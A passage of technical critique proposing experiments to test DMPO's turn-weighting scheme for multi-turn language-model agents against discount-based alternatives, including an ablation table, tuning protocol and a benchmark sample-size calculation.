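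| $\gamma^{t-1}$ and DMPO's $\phi(t,T)$ | The particular weights that DMPO derives |
| $\phi(t,T)$ and $\phi(t,T_{\max})$, with one maximum length for all | Adjusting for each trajectory's own length |
| Equal weights and $1/T$ | Averaging, with no preference for early turns |
| Linear weights that fall, and the same weights reversed | Whether early turns deserve more weight than late ones |

Each version needs its own $\beta$, as in the length-normalization test by Huang and colleagues. This value should be chosen on validation tasks that are not used for the final scores. The versions that use $\gamma$ should get no more tuning attempts than the others. Running the experiment on both noisy and clean failures, and on pairs with equal and unequal lengths, would show when each kind of weight helps.

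A fair test would compare DMPO's weights, $\phi$, with the best discount weights, not just with those at the same $\gamma$. In a five-turn conversation, discounting with $\gamma = 0.7$ gives weights of 1, 0.70, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24, all within about 0.08 of $\phi$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Two agents trained with such similar weights would probably perform almost equally well. Even if $\phi$ clearly performed better, that would support the weights rather than the occupancy argument, because in a conversation the occupancy penalty is just a policy penalty with the same weights.

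The experiment would also need more test tasks. Suppose two agents get different results on 20% of the tasks in a pass-or-fail benchmark. With 200 tasks, about the size of the current test sets, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is 3.2 points. For a three-point difference to be twice its standard error, the test set would need about 890 tasks.
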